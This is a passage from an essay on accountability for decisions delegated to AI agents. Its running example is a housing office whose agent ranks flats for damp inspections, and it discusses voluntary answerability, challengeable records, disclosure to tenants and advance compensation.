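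Compensation also doesn't provide the explanation that the office owes. An office that has passed all its losses to a supplier may treat the matter as closed, but it still chose to put a chain of agents between itself and its tenants. Having the agent stop and ask for fresh authority does more for accountability, because it returns the decision to somebody who can explain it. But if the agent asks too often, that person will approve everything, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. They want systems to let routine steps through and demand a written justification when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

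### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Sometimes an agent will do harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. The owner may then not be responsible for that harm, and a victim who asks for an explanation could truthfully be told that there is nobody to give it. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener suggests a solution in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), which assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether people can close them by choice.

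Kiener compares taking responsibility to giving consent. Just by agreeing to an operation, a patient makes permissible what would otherwise be an assault. Kiener thinks people can similarly take responsibility for what an AI system does by declaring that they take it. Champagne and Tonkens had earlier proposed that a military commander accept, in advance, liability to blame and punishment for harm done by autonomous weapons under her command. Kiener rejects this and holds that people make themselves *answerable* for the harm, which they can do before or after it happens.

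Answerability seems the right kind of responsibility to volunteer for. People don't become guilty by saying they are, and it would be unfair to punish a volunteer for something she could not have prevented. But anyone can promise to explain. The housing manager could tell tenants, "If the agent misses your flat, come to me, even if I could not have found the mistake." If nobody knows why the agent ranked a sick tenant low, she could not tell him the reason. She could still tell him why she used the agent, find out what she still can, and make sure he gets an inspection.

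The proposal has a weakness in practice, because the people with the most to answer for are the least likely to volunteer. An organisation can deal with this by not starting the agent until someone with authority over the task volunteers. If the head of claims will not answer for an agent's decisions, that refusal is useful evidence about the agent.

A company could abuse the idea by getting a junior employee to "volunteer" to take responsibility. Her consent, even in writing, would mean little if she could lose her job for refusing, and she would become the human shield that the term "crumple zone" describes. Taking responsibility should also add a person whom victims can question, without releasing anybody who was already responsible. The manager's declaration does not excuse a vendor that hid a fault. A company that says it "takes full responsibility" and then declines to answer questions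 has not taken responsibility in Kiener's sense.

### Records that help the other side

Lawyers keep records to defend decisions, so the records tend to show that staff followed the procedure. A file may hold 40 pages of approvals and nothing that could show the decision was wrong. A good record lets other people challenge the decision. Mateescu's standard is that people should be able to reconstruct what the agent did, under whose authority, and for what purpose. He means the agent's users, and a delegation could meet his five conditions for them while leaving tenants unable to reconstruct any of this. The housing office should therefore apply the standard to tenants as well.

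The office could send each tenant their own entry, such as "Rank 4,812. Last repair: window, 2023. No photograph received." The office cannot check all 11,700 rankings itself, but a tenant who sent three photographs, or whose window nobody ever repaired, would quickly see the error. Tenants' corrections would not prove that the ranking was sound, since the agent might have weighed correct facts badly, but they would expose one common source of error with little effort.

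Keeping records creates a privacy risk, because a letter about damp may mention a child's asthma and every stored copy can leak. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that where data are sensitive, a trusted third party could confirm what happened without releasing the raw logs, but a tenant's lawyer would then have to trust the third party. Fuller records also give claimants more to use, which is why managers resist them. The best safeguard against records written only for defence is to include what the organisation's advocate would leave out, such as the doubts people raised, the product the office rejected, and the complaints that turned out to be justified.

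### Telling people that nobody checked

The office should tell tenants that an agent ranked their flats and that nobody has checked the ranking. This will probably cause some alarm, but tenants whose flats are dangerous have reason to be alarmed. If 3% of the 11,700 unvisited tenants phone the office, it will get about 350 calls. At ten minutes each, these will take both clerks most of a week.

A better objection is that the people who ring will be the confident ones with time to spare. If callers get visits, inspectors will go to tenants who are good at complaining, and a frightened or sick tenant who ranked just as high will lose their place. The office can reduce this problem by letting callers correct the facts in their entries. Clerks should then compare the corrected entry with the others, without moving anybody up for persistence.

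A disclosure also fails if nobody reads it, so it belongs in the first lines of the letter, next to the result: "We are not planning to visit your flat before winter. An AI agent made this ranking and nobody has checked it. If your walls are wet or somebody is ill, ring this number." The office can test the letter by telephoning 50 tenants at random and asking who decided not to visit them. If 40 of them say "the computer", the letter has failed, even if it was accurate.

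### Deciding beforehand who pays

A tenant who falls ill may wait years for compensation while the office and the seller of the agent blame each other. The office should state in advance who will pay, for what, and how to claim. It is hard to prove that a ranking caused an illness, so the office could pay a fixed sum whenever an inspector later finds that a flat it passed over was already dangerous, whether or not anybody was careless.

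The promise also lets the manager estimate what her decision may cost. If one in a hundred of the 11,700 unvisited flats is dangerous and all 117 come to light, at £1,000 each the office will owe £117,000. If extra inspectors would cost less, she should probably hire them. But an office can also come to treat the payments as the price of not looking, like the insurer that pays for every lawsuit and changes nothing. Reporting each payment to the person who owns the task, with the reason the agent missed the flat if known, makes the mistakes harder to ignore.

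Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for agents that trade with one another. The agent's side deposits money before the work starts, and the work counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period. A panel settles disputes that the parties cannot settle themselves. If an error emerges after the deadline, the agent loses reputation but no money. This scheme has two gaps for the housing office. Only the office could challenge the work, because the tenant is not a party to the contract. Damp may also take a whole winter to make somebody ill, so the period for claims should run well past the spring.

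The seller may well owe the office money under such a contract. But the tenant should not have to pursue a company he has never dealt with, so the office should pay him itself and then recover what it can from the seller.
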